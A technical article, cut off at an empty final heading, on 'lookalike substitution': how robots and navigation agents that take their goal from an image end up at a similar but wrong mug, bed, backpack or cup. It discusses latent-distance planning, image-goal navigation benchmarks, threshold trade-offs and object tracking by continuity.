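# Lookalike substitution: how agents given a goal image reach the wrong object, key or person

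## How a picture becomes a goal, and what it leaves unsaid

A user shows a robot a photograph of her mug and asks it to fetch the mug. The robot finds one of the same make on a colleague's desk, matches it to the photograph and brings it back. The robot counts the task as complete, but the user has somebody else's mug. This error, called lookalike substitution, can occur in any agent that takes its goal from a picture and measures progress by how closely what it sees matches that picture. Researchers build such agents to find objects in buildings, handle things on a table and follow people.

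A goal image shows the agent the result or object that the user wants. Goal images are convenient because nobody has to write a formula that scores outcomes or describe the object in words. But a photograph of a mug shows only what the mug looks like, not whether the user wants that particular mug or would accept any mug of that kind.

### From pixels to a plan

Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel works badly because a small camera shift changes nearly every pixel even when the scene stays the same. Designers therefore pass each picture through an encoder, a neural network f that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They hope pictures with similar content will get similar embeddings. The agent computes f(g) once for the goal image g and keeps it as a fixed reference.

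A world model, usually a second network, takes the embedding of the current camera image and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the embedding of the image the camera would record after those actions. The agent then computes the latent distance D between that prediction and f(g). A planner tries many candidate sequences and keeps the one with the lowest D. The agent carries out the first action or actions, takes a new picture and plans again. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) stresses that the latent distance alone ranks the candidates. Anything the user cares about therefore affects what the agent does only if it changes D.

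V-JEPA 2-AC, a system from Meta, is a well-documented example. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They masked patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the embeddings of those patches from the rest of the clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a world model of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The training data had no labels for the task or for success.

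The encoder takes a picture of 256 by 256 pixels and returns a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each, or 360,448 numbers in all. The distance is the L1 distance: subtract the two lists entry by entry, ignore the signs, and add up. If an embedding had only three entries, a goal of (4, 1, 7) and a prediction of (4, 2, 5) would lie 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 apart. In symbols, the planner looks for the actions a₁ … a_T that minimise

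‖P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − f(g)‖₁,

where P is the world model, z the embedding of the current image, and s the position of the arm and the state of its gripper.

Assran and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to search for actions. The planner draws a batch of random actions from a bell curve, scores each one, then shifts and narrows the curve to fit the best few before drawing again. In the runs with reported timings, the planner drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds, looked one action ahead, and took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. Each action could move the gripper up to about 13 centimetres.

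A planner that looks such a short way ahead does badly when the arm must first make the picture less like the goal. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the team therefore supplied two sub-goal images as well as the final one. The first showed the object in the gripper and the second showed it near its destination. The arm switched images by step count, working towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the last for four. The published account of the planning procedure gives no distance at which the arm counts as finished.

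The team tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it completed pick-and-place in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a robot policy that learns by imitating demonstrations, completed the same two pick-and-place tasks in 15% and 10% of trials. Even with so few trials, these gaps are large enough to be good evidence that latent distance can steer an arm. The results provide little evidence on whether it can distinguish one cup from a similar one, because the success rates do not separate missed grips from wrong choices of object.

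The distance is also an approximate guide to movement. When the team mapped it for one reaching task, the movement with the lowest value was in the right direction but about half as long as the correct one. Replanning after each action makes this error tolerable because the arm can cover the remaining gap in later moves. Replanning helps much less when the arm is heading for the wrong object, because the arm will keep approaching it as long as the distance keeps falling.

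### What has followed V-JEPA 2-AC

Meta's researchers have since replaced the encoder with V-JEPA 2.1, which retains more spatial detail, according to *DepState-JEPA* (Liang, Na and colleagues, 2026). The closest successor to the whole system is *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), which put world models of up to 8 billion parameters on top of the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and trained them on 23 datasets from 12 robot platforms. It kept the L1 distance and the cross-entropy search but dropped the sub-goals, so the system had to plan the whole task from a single image of the final state. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The researchers caution against a direct comparison with V-JEPA 2-AC, and the lower pick-and-place figure partly reflects a harder test.

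Other groups have changed how the predictions are structured. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a model with object-structured predictions reached 86.1% across four families of arm tasks with visual goals, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Dividing a scene into objects should make it easier to tell which object has moved where, but it does not by itself show whether an object is the right one of its kind.

Specifying a goal by image has the advantage of not depending on vocabulary. Zholus and colleagues tested their own robot model alongside two that take written instructions. One of those two, π0.5, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but in none of the lifting trials, and the researchers suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. However, a photograph has no equivalent of the word "my" in a written instruction.

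### One photograph, two goals

Only one particular object or person can satisfy an instance goal, while any member of a kind can satisfy a category goal. The user who wants the mug her daughter gave her has an instance goal, and the object she means is the target. A guest who wants something to drink from has a category goal, but might hand the robot the same photograph. In that case f(g) is also the same, so the planner described above will rank every action identically for both people. If the robot brings the colleague's mug, it satisfies the guest's goal but not the owner's.

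Laboratory tests can easily hide this ambiguity. Zholus and colleagues made their goal images on the robot itself by running the arm through a set motion and placing the object by hand in the grasping position. Such an image shows the very object that the arm will handle, in the same surroundings and through the same cameras. If the table holds only one object of that kind, the instance goal and the category goal pick out the same object, so a success doesn't show which goal the system would have pursued had there been two. A photograph taken on the user's phone in another room last week is a harder case. An agent would typically compare it with its views of candidate objects, one after another, but would encode and compare the images in the same way.

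One might object that the photograph does settle the matter, since it is, after all, a photograph of her mug and of no other. That is true, but the fact that makes it true lies outside the image. The philosopher David Kaplan, in *Quantifying In* (1968), drew the distinction needed here while working on a different problem, namely what makes a belief a belief about one particular person. He separated two aspects of a picture. Its descriptive content consists of the features that make it resemble someone. Its genetic character is the chain of causes that produced it. A picture is *of* a person, in Kaplan's sense, if that person played a significant part in the chain and also served as the picture's object. (The second condition keeps an artist's paintings from all being of the artist.)

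A picture can fail to resemble the person it is of, and it may resemble someone else. Kaplan remarks that one recent photograph of him looks like the entertainer Steve Allen, but it is still a photograph of Kaplan. A picture of one twin that resembles him will also resemble his brother. If the twins sit separately for their portraits, the two paintings could even be indistinguishable, though each would be of a different man.

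When an encoder computes f(g) from a goal image of a mug, it uses only the pixels, which show what the mug looks like but not which of two identical mugs was photographed. Even a record of which mug was photographed would not always identify the target, because the user may want a different one. A customer who points to a picture in a shop's catalogue wants any mug like the one shown, which the photographer may have thrown away long ago. An owner who never photographed her own mug might use the same picture to show a robot what hers looks like. The photographed mug is a sensible first guess at the target, but the target depends on what the user intends.

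### A formal definition

Let o be the image that the agent sees at the end of its run, x the object it has found, reached or gripped in o, and t the target. Let ε be the stopping threshold, the largest distance at which the agent treats its goal as achieved. Given an instance goal, lookalike substitution occurs when

D(f(o), f(g)) ≤ ε and x ≠ t.

The object x is then a lookalike, meaning that the agent's measure of success distinguishes it poorly, or not at all, from the target. Substitution requires both conditions. If a robot knocks over the wrong mug while the distance is still high, it has made an ordinary mistake, which its own measure registers as a failure. If it sets the right mug down in the wrong place, it has also failed, but not by substitution. Substitution resembles specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the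 intended outcome.

Some agents, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, run for a set number of steps and have no threshold. For these agents, the test is instead a comparison between the image o_x that would result from success with the lookalike and the image o_t that would result from success with the target. If D(f(o_x), f(g)) is no greater than D(f(o_t), f(g)), the distance measure does not favor the target, and the planner will tend to choose the object that is easier to reach.

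A stricter threshold does not solve the problem, because the right mug rarely produces a distance of zero. The light changes, the handle points another way, or a hand covers part of the rim. If such changes produce distances of up to δ, an agent needs ε to be at least δ to recognise the mug reliably, and every other object that scores below δ then passes too. A twin seen from the front may well match the photograph better than the target does from behind, in which case tightening the threshold makes the robot reject the right mug before it rejects the wrong one.

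### Where the difference gets lost

**The encoder drops the distinguishing detail.** Two mugs may look different in the images, perhaps because one has a chipped rim, and still receive nearly the same embedding. V-JEPA 2's training gives some reason to expect this. Assran and colleagues count it as an advantage that their encoder focuses on the predictable aspects of a scene and ignores unpredictable detail, such as the exact place of each blade of grass. This makes sense for predicting motion, but a chip in a rim is also hard to predict from its surroundings, and it may be the only visible mark of the right mug.

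The best measurements of such a loss concern position, not identity. Hara and Suzuki used linear regression to estimate the position of a robot's hand from the embeddings of four models, in a task where the hand had to come within 2 centimetres of its goal. The median error ranged from 2.1 to 4.0 centimetres, and V-JEPA 2 had the largest. Some of the missing information may be present in a form that linear regression cannot recover. When they trained one model with an added penalty for errors in hand position, the error fell to 0.14 centimetres. Supervising the hand alone did not significantly improve success at the task, but supervising the hand and the object together raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, from 30%. Information can therefore be present in an embedding without influencing the distance in the way the task requires. The same is probably true of the marks that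 distinguish two mugs, although this experiment did not test it.

The distance measure itself can be part of the problem. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) studied a simulated ball that had to reach a goal in the same room or through a doorway in the next one. Plain latent distance often favoured spots just across the wall from the goal, which looked right but were far from it by the only open route. They left the encoder and the world model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the embeddings before the comparison. Success rose from 54% to 98% over 50 trials, and from 6 to 24 of the 25 trials in which the goal was in the other room. The frozen embeddings evidently held enough information, but plain distance used it poorly. In V-JEPA 2-AC, a mug that fills four of the 256 grid cells supplies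 under 2% of the terms in the distance sum. That share is only a rough guide to the mug's influence, since the numbers in each cell also reflect other parts of the picture, but a small error in the arm's position could plausibly outweigh the pattern on the mug.

The world model can lose a difference that the encoder has kept. Zholus and colleagues turned predicted embeddings back into video and found that larger models preserved the identity of objects better over long predictions. The videos are imperfect evidence, because the network that generates them also adds detail that wasn't in the embeddings.

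**The camera never records the detail.** If a 256-pixel-wide image shows a view one metre across, each pixel covers about 4 millimetres, and a hairline crack in the glaze leaves little or no trace. No encoder can recover what the image does not contain. Better hardware helps here, and so does a closer view. The RoboJEPA arm had a second camera on its wrist, and its training included images of up to 480 by 640 pixels. But the goal image must be just as sharp, so a close view of the crack doesn't help if the user took her photograph from across the kitchen.

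Two mugs from one production run may match down to the last visible mark. If they produce the same image, no encoder f can tell them apart, because a function always returns the same output for the same input. The value of D(f(o), f(g)) is then the same for both mugs, regardless of training or resolution. The owner knows which mug is hers because she left it by the sink this morning. An agent could use the same kind of knowledge if it kept the mug in view from the moment she pointed it out, or if it remembered the mug's place on the shelf, though that memory would be reliable only as long as nobody moved the mugs while the camera was turned away.

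## Stopping at the wrong bed or backpack when searching a building

A robot searching a building passes many objects of the same kind and must decide at each one whether to stop, whereas a robot arm at a laboratory table may have only one cup within reach. Researchers can therefore use building searches to count how often an agent given a picture of one object stops at another. The trials of V-JEPA 2-AC did not show how often this happens.

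Most of these agents use one procedure to explore the building and a separate test to decide whether each camera image shows the object in the goal image. Few steer by latent distance. If a lookalike passes the test, the agent goes to it, stops and counts the search as finished.

### A photograph of one particular bed

In earlier navigation research, a goal image usually showed the view from a random spot in a simulated building, and the agent had to reach that spot. Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, objected that such an image may show only a blank wall. They also thought it unrealistic to require users to take the picture with the robot's camera at the robot's height. In the task they proposed, the goal image shows an object and may come from any camera. If it shows a bed, the agent has an instance goal: it must find that particular bed, and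 stopping at any other bed counts as a failure. The older task of object-goal navigation sets a category goal, because it gives the agent only a word such as "bed" and accepts any bed.

The benchmark uses 3D scans of real buildings and six kinds of target: chairs, beds, toilets, couches, plants and televisions. To make the goal images, the team placed virtual cameras around each object, between half a metre and two metres away. A valid image had to show more than 70% of the object's observable surface, and the object had to fill more than 0.02 + 0.0232A of the frame, where A is its observable surface area. If A is in square metres, a couch with 4 square metres of observable surface needs to fill only about 11% of the image, and the rest can show the room.

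Krantz and colleagues remark that some objects, such as toilets, look so generic that only their surroundings can distinguish them. Two toilets of the same model may look alike in every close-up, but only one may stand next to a blue bath mat. Like the mug's place by the sink, the mat identifies the target only until somebody moves things, but people move toilets and beds far less often than mugs or backpacks.

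As a baseline, the team trained a single neural network to turn the camera image, depth readings, the agent's position and the goal image directly into movements. The network learned by trial and error over 3.5 billion steps on 64 graphics processors. In buildings it had not seen, it succeeded in 5.5% of searches. It did far better on the training searches, so it had probably memorised much about those buildings without learning to compare pictures in general. The success rate does not distinguish stops at lookalikes from searches that found nothing.

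### Matching points instead of whole pictures

A year later, Krantz, Gervet and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images*, built a much better agent from existing components without further training. The agent, Mod-IIN, keeps a map and explores by heading for the nearest edge of the known area. At every step it compares the camera image with the goal image. A network called SuperPoint picks out keypoints, small distinctive spots such as the corner of a cushion, and describes each with 256 numbers. Another network, SuperGlue, pairs keypoints in the two images and gives each pair a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidences add up to at least 24.5, the agent treats the target as found. It then marks the object's position on the map using the matched points that lie on the object, plans a path there, follows it and stops.

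Mod-IIN succeeded in 56.1% of 1,000 searches in unfamiliar buildings. None of the searches required changing floors. The 2022 baseline succeeded in 8.3% of the same searches, and OVRL-v2, a stronger learned agent that the team trained for this task, succeeded in 24.8%.

The researchers also tried a test much closer to latent distance. They encoded each image as a single embedding, a list of numbers, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they align in direction and equals 1 when the directions are the same. The success rate was 13.8% with the encoder ResNet-50 and 9.7% with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. These versions also used a cruder way of locating the object, but keypoint matching with the same crude method still reached 48.8%. In 86% of searches with ResNet-50 and 92% with CLIP, the agent used up its 1,000 steps, usually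 because it never recognised the target, so accepting lookalikes was not the main cause of failure.

With the crude method, the agent went to the nearest visible object of the right category once the images matched. Success was about 7 percentage points lower than when the agent went to the matched points. Some of that loss probably comes from rooms with several chairs, where the agent recognised the scene correctly but walked to the wrong chair.

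*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) studies a related, older task, reaching the place where a picture was taken, using agents that differ in how they compare the goal picture with their current view. Under realistic collision rules, agents that encoded the images separately and combined only the embeddings succeeded in 7% to 13% of searches, compared with 32% to 45% for agents that stacked the images before encoding them, which let the network compare local parts. A larger network that had already learned to compare image patches reached 82%, though that figure also reflects its extra training. Monaci and colleagues note that separate encoding does less harm if the embeddings keep enough spatial structure. V-JEPA 2's encoder produces a grid of 256 cells, which keeps far more spatial structure than a single vector for the whole image, so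 these figures do not carry over directly to V-JEPA 2-AC.

Krantz and colleagues examined 100 of Mod-IIN's failed searches. In 41, the target came into view but the agent did not recognise it. In 23, the agent accepted a false match. The rest failed because of exploration, errors in locating the target on the map, or path planning. Since 44% of all searches failed, false matches would account for roughly one search in ten. Many of these false matches came from features in the camera image that correctly matched the background of the goal image, rather than from a lookalike object.

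The same use of the background can help when objects are identical. In one search the team describes, the agent went to the right dining chair in a building with several identical ones. It could tell them apart by their surroundings because it matched keypoints across the whole frame before picking out those on the chair. This is a single example, and the benchmark does not measure how often such searches succeed. The team also tested the system on a real robot in an office and an apartment, using goal photos taken on a phone, and it succeeded in seven of eight runs.

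### Walking closer before deciding

Mod-IIN applies one threshold at every distance. A threshold that is too low lets the agent accept images that do not show the target, while one that is too high makes it walk past the target. Krantz and colleagues compared 2,270 goal images of 121 objects in pairs and chose the threshold that best balanced the share of accepted pairs that showed the same object against the share of same-object pairs that were accepted. When they later ran the whole system with a range of thresholds on 400 training searches, the same value gave the highest success rate.

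A chair across a large room covers few pixels and yields few keypoints. A threshold for matched keypoints that is strict enough to reject the wrong chair at close range may also reject the right chair from across the room. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-aware Exploration-Verification-Exploitation for Instance ImageGoal Navigation*, measured this effect on pairs of images taken at different distances. When they required 100 matched keypoints, the test recognised almost none of the most distant targets.

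Their system, IEVE, can postpone the decision. It first identifies the category of object in the goal image, then treats every object of that category it finds while exploring as a possible target. From far away, only a very high number of matched keypoints confirms the target. If the number is lower, the agent walks closer and keeps comparing, and the number required for confirmation falls with distance. If very few keypoints match even at close range, the agent rejects the object and resumes its search. In one example, the agent noticed a similar bed at step 5, examined it until step 12, moved on and found the right bed at step 95.

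IEVE succeeded in 68.4% of searches with one object-labelling network and 70.2% with a stronger one, compared with 56.1% for Mod-IIN. Approaching and verifying accounts for only part of the difference. When Lei and colleagues replaced it with a single fixed threshold, success fell from 68.4% to 62.0% in one version of the system and from 66.6% to 59.0% in another. The other changes, which include different networks for finding and matching keypoints, presumably account for the rest. IEVE still made recognition errors. Success rose to 85.0% when the simulator identified the target for the agent, and the gap of about 15 points between this and the best ordinary version includes missed targets as well as wrong stops.

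An agent that moves closer will see the pattern on a cushion that was a blur from the doorway, but if two beds have the same frame and bedding, it will have to tell them apart by the room around them.

### Personal belongings on a blank background

A child's teddy bear may turn up in any room, so a photograph of it in last week's surroundings may not help an agent find it today. *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments* (Barsellotti, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for this situation. The researchers inserted 338 3D models of personal belongings into the same collection of scanned buildings the earlier benchmark used. The models fall into 18 categories, including backpacks, keys, mugs and shoes. The agent receives three images of its target on a neutral background, showing the front, back and top. It has 1,000 steps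 to stop within a metre of the target.

Each building also contains lookalikes, here meaning other objects of the target's category. Training searches have up to six, and the 1,193 searches used for scoring have up to three, with an average of 2.9. The team chose the object models by hand for realism and uniqueness, so a lookalike should differ visibly from the target, at least from nearby. None of the objects used for scoring appears in the training searches.

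The most successful agent explores in the same way as Mod-IIN but recognises objects with DINOv2, an image encoder trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 produces an embedding for each patch in a grid over the camera image. The agent computes the cosine similarity between each patch's embedding and the target's. If any patch scores above 0.5, the agent marks that spot on its map, walks there and stops. This is almost the stopping rule D(f(o), f(g)) ≤ ε, but with a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance.

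This agent reached the target in 14.84% of searches and ended within a metre of another object of the same category in 26.15% (its category error). The similarity test was very good at finding the right kind of object but much worse at finding the right one. Of the camera images that passed the test, 55% showed the target, 42% showed a lookalike and 3% showed neither.

The results for individual categories show that category error excludes stops at the target itself, though its written definition is ambiguous. For toys, category error was only 3.12% even though the agent succeeded in 26.56% of searches. The measure does include some accidental stops. In searches for watches, the agent never registered a match, yet 7.69% of searches ended near another watch, presumably because the agent happened to be there when its steps ran out. If such accidents were equally common in all searches without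 a match, which made up 44% of the total, they would explain about 3 of the 26 percentage points of overall category error. Even after this correction, wrong stops clearly outnumber right ones.

With 2.9 lookalikes for each target, an agent that stopped at a random object of the right category would choose correctly about 26% of the time. The DINOv2 agent was at the target in roughly 36% of the searches that ended near some object of the right category. The embeddings evidently retained some information about the individual object, but at this threshold it gave the agent only a modest advantage over guessing.

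The results vary widely between categories. In the table below, similarity is the average cosine similarity between DINOv2 embeddings of the front views of different objects in the same category. The next column gives the share of searches in which at least one camera image passed the test.

| Category | Similarity | Searches with a match | Success | Category error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.85 | 62.7% | 10.5% | 32.8% |
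| Headphones | 0.76 | 84.6% | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| Shoes | 0.63 | 95.4% | 16.9% | 44.6% |
| Watches | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| Teddy bears | 0.55 | 91.2% | 19.1% | 52.9% |
| Laptops | 0.35 | 93.9% | 21.5% | 49.2% |
| Mugs | 0.30 | 22.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Toys | 0.14 | 48.4% | 26.6% | 3.1% |

Barsellotti and colleagues report that the agent tends to stop at the wrong object more often in categories whose members have similar embeddings. Shoes and toys fit this pattern well, but laptops and watches do not. Watches have fairly similar embeddings, but the agent made few wrong stops because it could hardly detect them. Keys and wallets, which are also small, had success rates of zero too. Laptops have less similar embeddings but are easy to spot, and the agent stopped at the wrong one in about half of its searches. The agent seldom registered a match for mugs, but 92% of the images that did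 match showed the right mug. A low category error can thus mean that the agent distinguishes objects well or that it rarely notices them.

The team then removed the lookalikes and left everything else in place. Success with DINOv2 rose from 14.84% to 23.13%, and 96% of the matching images now showed the target. This rise of about 8 points is much smaller than the 26% of searches that had ended beside a lookalike. In most of those searches, then, the agent would have failed even without a lookalike, often because it would never have detected the target. For the success rate, lookalikes are therefore a secondary problem, and detecting small objects matters more. The two failures differ for the user, however, because an agent that stops at the wrong backpack records a success, while one that runs out of steps records a failure it can report.

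Agents trained as a single network to do the whole task made the same mistake. The best of them, ZSON, succeeded in 9.14% of searches and had a category error of 21.12%, even though it was rewarded in training for reaching the true target. Without lookalikes, its success rate rose only to 10.39%.

Keypoint matching with SuperGlue, as in Mod-IIN, succeeded in only 3.27% of searches, down from 56% on the earlier benchmark. An adapted version of IEVE succeeded in 3.52%, down from 70%. Barsellotti and colleagues attribute SuperGlue's poor result to the neutral background, since the earlier benchmark had shown each object in the place where the agent would find it. That is plausible, but a wallet is also far smaller than a bed, and the team had to replace some of IEVE's components, so it is unknown how much of each drop is due to the missing surroundings.

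### Where to set the threshold

An agent that often stops at lookalikes could use a stricter similarity test, but, as with the photographed mug, that test would also reject many views of the target.

The recognition methods that Barsellotti and colleagues compared show both ends of this trade-off. With DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, only 1.4% of matching images showed a lookalike, but the agent registered a match in 24% of searches and succeeded in 4.0%. With DINOv2, the agent registered matches in 56% of searches and reached the target almost four times as often, but it also stopped at lookalikes much more often. Because DINO and DINOv2 are different encoders, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold. The team had already tuned the threshold for each method on training searches, so a simple adjustment would probably not have helped much.

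A test with written goals comes closer to isolating the effect. OWL, a network that finds objects from a description, first received a detailed description of the target, such as "a yellow backpack with red straps", and then only the category name, with the threshold unchanged. The category name produced higher match scores overall, so the change worked rather like lowering the threshold. Success rose from 7.29% to 7.79%, while wrong stops, measured as category error, rose from 12.66% to 19.96%.

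Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the robot will do when it arrives. Mod-IIN is meant to give equal weight to avoiding false matches and finding true ones, which is reasonable for a robot that only has to look at a chair. If the robot's job is to throw out an old backpack, stopping at the wrong one is far worse than missing the target, so its owner would want a stricter threshold, even if more searches ended with nothing found.

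The trade-off eases only if the agent has better evidence, so that the scores of targets and lookalikes overlap less. IEVE gets this evidence by moving closer, and goal images that include the object's surroundings also provide it. Barsellotti and colleagues suggest that future agents should approach tables, sofas and other surfaces that may hold small belongings, because an agent cannot confirm a match for something as small as a watch from across the room.

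### Returning to the place in the picture

An agent can also make the opposite error and treat an example image as a picture of one particular place. Seo and Yoon (2026), in *Attacca*, found evidence of this in Minecraft. Their goal images use a mask to mark the target, such as diamond ore. Any diamond ore will do, and the image may come from a different game world.

The researchers tested ROCKET-2, an agent that imitates recorded human play. In its training, each goal image came from the same world as the recording. In one run, they gave it an image of the ore, taken from far away in the world where it was playing. The agent found the ore and approached it, then backed away until its view resembled the goal image and stayed there without mining anything.

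The success rates fit the same explanation. Over two tasks, with 100 attempts for each kind of image, ROCKET-2 succeeded in 75% of attempts when the goal image was a close view from the same world, 24% when it was a distant view from the same world, and 30% when it came from another world. An agent that tries to reproduce the goal image will do well with close views, because reproducing them brings it within reach of the target.

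Seo and Yoon trained their agent, Attacca, with goal images from other worlds, so it could never succeed by reproducing the view in the image. It reached 89% with both kinds of same-world image and 81% with images from another world. Attacca also learned to mark the target in its current view and to distinguish between searching, approaching and interacting, so the change of goal images may not explain all of the improvement.

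This remedy has a drawback if the user wants one particular thing. Attacca's training pairs every goal image with a recording in which the player finds a different object of the same class, so the agent learns to treat all members of the class as interchangeable. That suits a player who needs diamonds, but an agent trained the same way on household objects would learn to accept any backpack when shown a picture of one. The designers of such a robot would have to train it on both kinds of goal, finding a particular object and finding any object of a class, and give the user a way to indicate, apart from the picture, which kind she means.

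## Fetching an identical mug

Two mugs from the same production run may have no differences that a robot can detect. If a user asks for her own mug and the robot brings the other, whether anything has gone wrong depends on why she wanted hers.

The other mug may belong to a colleague, who will come back to find it gone. He may have drunk from it while he had a cold. It may hold decaffeinated coffee, which looks like regular coffee. *MaskHarness-WAM* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from laboratory work, where a robot may have to move and inspect test tubes that look the same but hold different samples.

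Another sensor could resolve some of these cases, such as a scale to distinguish a full mug from an empty one or a chemical test to distinguish two samples. But no measurement of the two mugs will show which one the user owns, because ownership depends on what people have done with a mug, which need not leave a trace on it.

The same is true of sentimental value. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy any object. In fact, an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a replica. The children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for a toy or blanket they were attached to than for a toy they just liked. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the thing they took to bed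 every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

In a second study, six-year-olds saw a metal goblet and its apparent copy. The researchers told some children that the original was special because it was made of precious metal, and others that it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. Children who heard about the metal thought the copy was worth as much as the original, while those who heard about the Queen often valued the original more. The goblets looked the same in both cases, so only the story can explain the difference.

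A few minutes of ownership can be enough to make an adult prefer one of several identical objects. *Exploring the Influence of Object Similarity and Desirability on Children's Ownership Identification* (Hartley and Bird, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which Gelman and colleagues showed people three objects and assigned them one. Adults named their own object as their favourite more often than chance would predict when the three were exactly alike, but not when they differed.

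Often, though, the user doesn't mind which mug the robot brings. Either will do for a guest who wants a drink, or for an owner who bought six matching mugs and uses whichever is clean. The robot then achieves the user's goal even though it cannot tell the mugs apart. But a swap can still matter when the user doesn't notice it, since she could catch a cold from her colleague's mug.

### Two mugs and a tray

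A picture of a whole scene can sometimes identify one of two duplicates by showing where it came from. Suppose the user's mug stands at place A on a shelf and its duplicate at place B. The goal image shows a mug on a tray, with A empty and B occupied, which suggests the mug came from A. The user might have taken the picture last week, after putting her own mug on the tray.

We can see how a planner would rank the possible outcomes by replacing the embedding with three numbers that record whether there is a mug on the tray, at A and at B. The goal is (1, 0, 1). At the start, the tray is empty and both places on the shelf are occupied, which gives (0, 1, 1). The L1 distance from the goal is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the camera and the goal image cover only the tray, only the first number counts.

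| Scene | Tray, A, B | Distance, whole scene | Distance, tray only | User's mug on the tray? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| User's mug on the tray | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Duplicate on the tray | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Duplicate on the tray, user's mug moved to B | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

With the whole scene in view, bringing the duplicate gets the agent no closer to the goal. It fills the tray but empties B, and A is still occupied when it should be empty. Lifting the user's mug lowers the distance from 2 to 1, while lifting the duplicate raises it to 3, so even a planner that looks only one step ahead would reach for the right mug.

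A real embedding protects much less well against fetching the wrong mug, because the two mug-sized patches of shelf that differ supply only a small share of the terms in a distance such as V-JEPA 2-AC's. An agent whose stopping threshold allows for changes in lighting might therefore stop with the duplicate on the tray.

The error disappears if A and B are out of frame, or if the goal image is a close-up of the mug. Either mug then brings the distance to zero, so the planner will tend to choose whichever is easier to reach.

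It also disappears if the agent brings the duplicate and then moves the user's mug from A to B. If the robot sets both mugs down at the right angle, every pixel matches the goal image, yet the wrong mug is on the tray. A planner could end up there while trying to recover from fetching the duplicate. Moving the user's mug to B brings the distance to zero in one move, while putting the right mug on the tray takes two, because the robot has to return the duplicate to B first. Both repairs end at the same distance, so distance alone gives the planner no reason to choose the longer one.

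When no sensor can distinguish two mugs, the correct scene and the wrong one differ only in how the mugs got there. The agent can identify the target only if it has recorded that history or can learn it from someone who knows it.

### Keeping track of one mug

The simplest record comes from watching. If an agent sees the user put down her mug and never loses sight of it, it can identify the mug by continuity: the mug in the next frame is the one nearest to where it was in the last. This works as long as no mug moves too far between frames. Let d be the longest distance that any mug can travel from one frame to the next, and Δ the shortest distance between any two mugs. The match is certain if

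2d < Δ.

If a mug could match two positions in the next frame, both would lie within d of its old position and so be at most 2d apart, which the condition rules out. If mugs stay at least 20 centimetres apart, each must move less than 10 centimetres between frames. At 30 frames per second, a camera can therefore follow mugs moving at almost 3 metres per second, but at one frame per second the limit drops to 10 centimetres per second, which is slower than most people carry a cup.

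Young children can follow identical objects in this way. Hartley and Bird set out three identical toys and told a child that one was hers and another was the experimenter's. The third had no owner. The experimenter then gathered the toys and put them in a row. Twenty typically developing children, averaging 4.7 years old, identified both their own toy and the experimenter's more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. Twenty autistic children with similar vocabularies did so for their own toy but not for the experimenter's. In the earlier experiment by Gelman and colleagues, three-year-olds succeeded with identical objects and two-year-olds did not.

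In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (March 2026), Liu and Lee gave a similar task to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures and videos. Their benchmark, VET-Bench, consists of 100 computer-generated videos of about 12 seconds each. Half show a ball under one of three identical cups, and half show a playing card that turns face down among two others. The cups or cards then change places in five swaps, and the model must say where the ball or card ended up, which it can't tell from any single frame.

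All the existing models scored close to one in three, which is chance. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was right in 34% of videos, and Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B in 30%. Each swap lasts two seconds, so a model that takes one frame per second gets only two frames of it, which Liu and Lee give as the theoretical minimum. Having so few frames may have hurt some models, but all of them scored near chance, whatever their frame rate. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

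In videos with no swaps, most models were nearly always right, since the opening frames show where the ball is. Accuracy fell sharply after a single swap and dropped to chance after a few more. The Gemini 3 models often failed even without swaps, because they described swaps that had never happened. Even with only two cups, the models did no better than chance.

The written answers suggest why. Some models gave an answer without showing any reasoning. Others summed up the whole shuffle in a phrase, such as that the cups had moved around and returned to their original positions. Gemini 3 Pro listed the swaps one by one and reasoned correctly from each to the next, but many of the swaps it listed were wrong because it had misperceived the shuffle.

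Liu and Lee also show that a test can easily hide this weakness. The Perception Test, an older benchmark, includes real videos of the cups game, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on them. Many clips contained transparent cups, or cups that looked different from one another, so a model could find the right cup without following it. When Liu and Lee kept only the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, the score fell to 31%. Similarly, a household robot that always brings its owner's mug in a kitchen where all the mugs look different may still lose track of it once somebody buys a duplicate.

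#### What the proof covers

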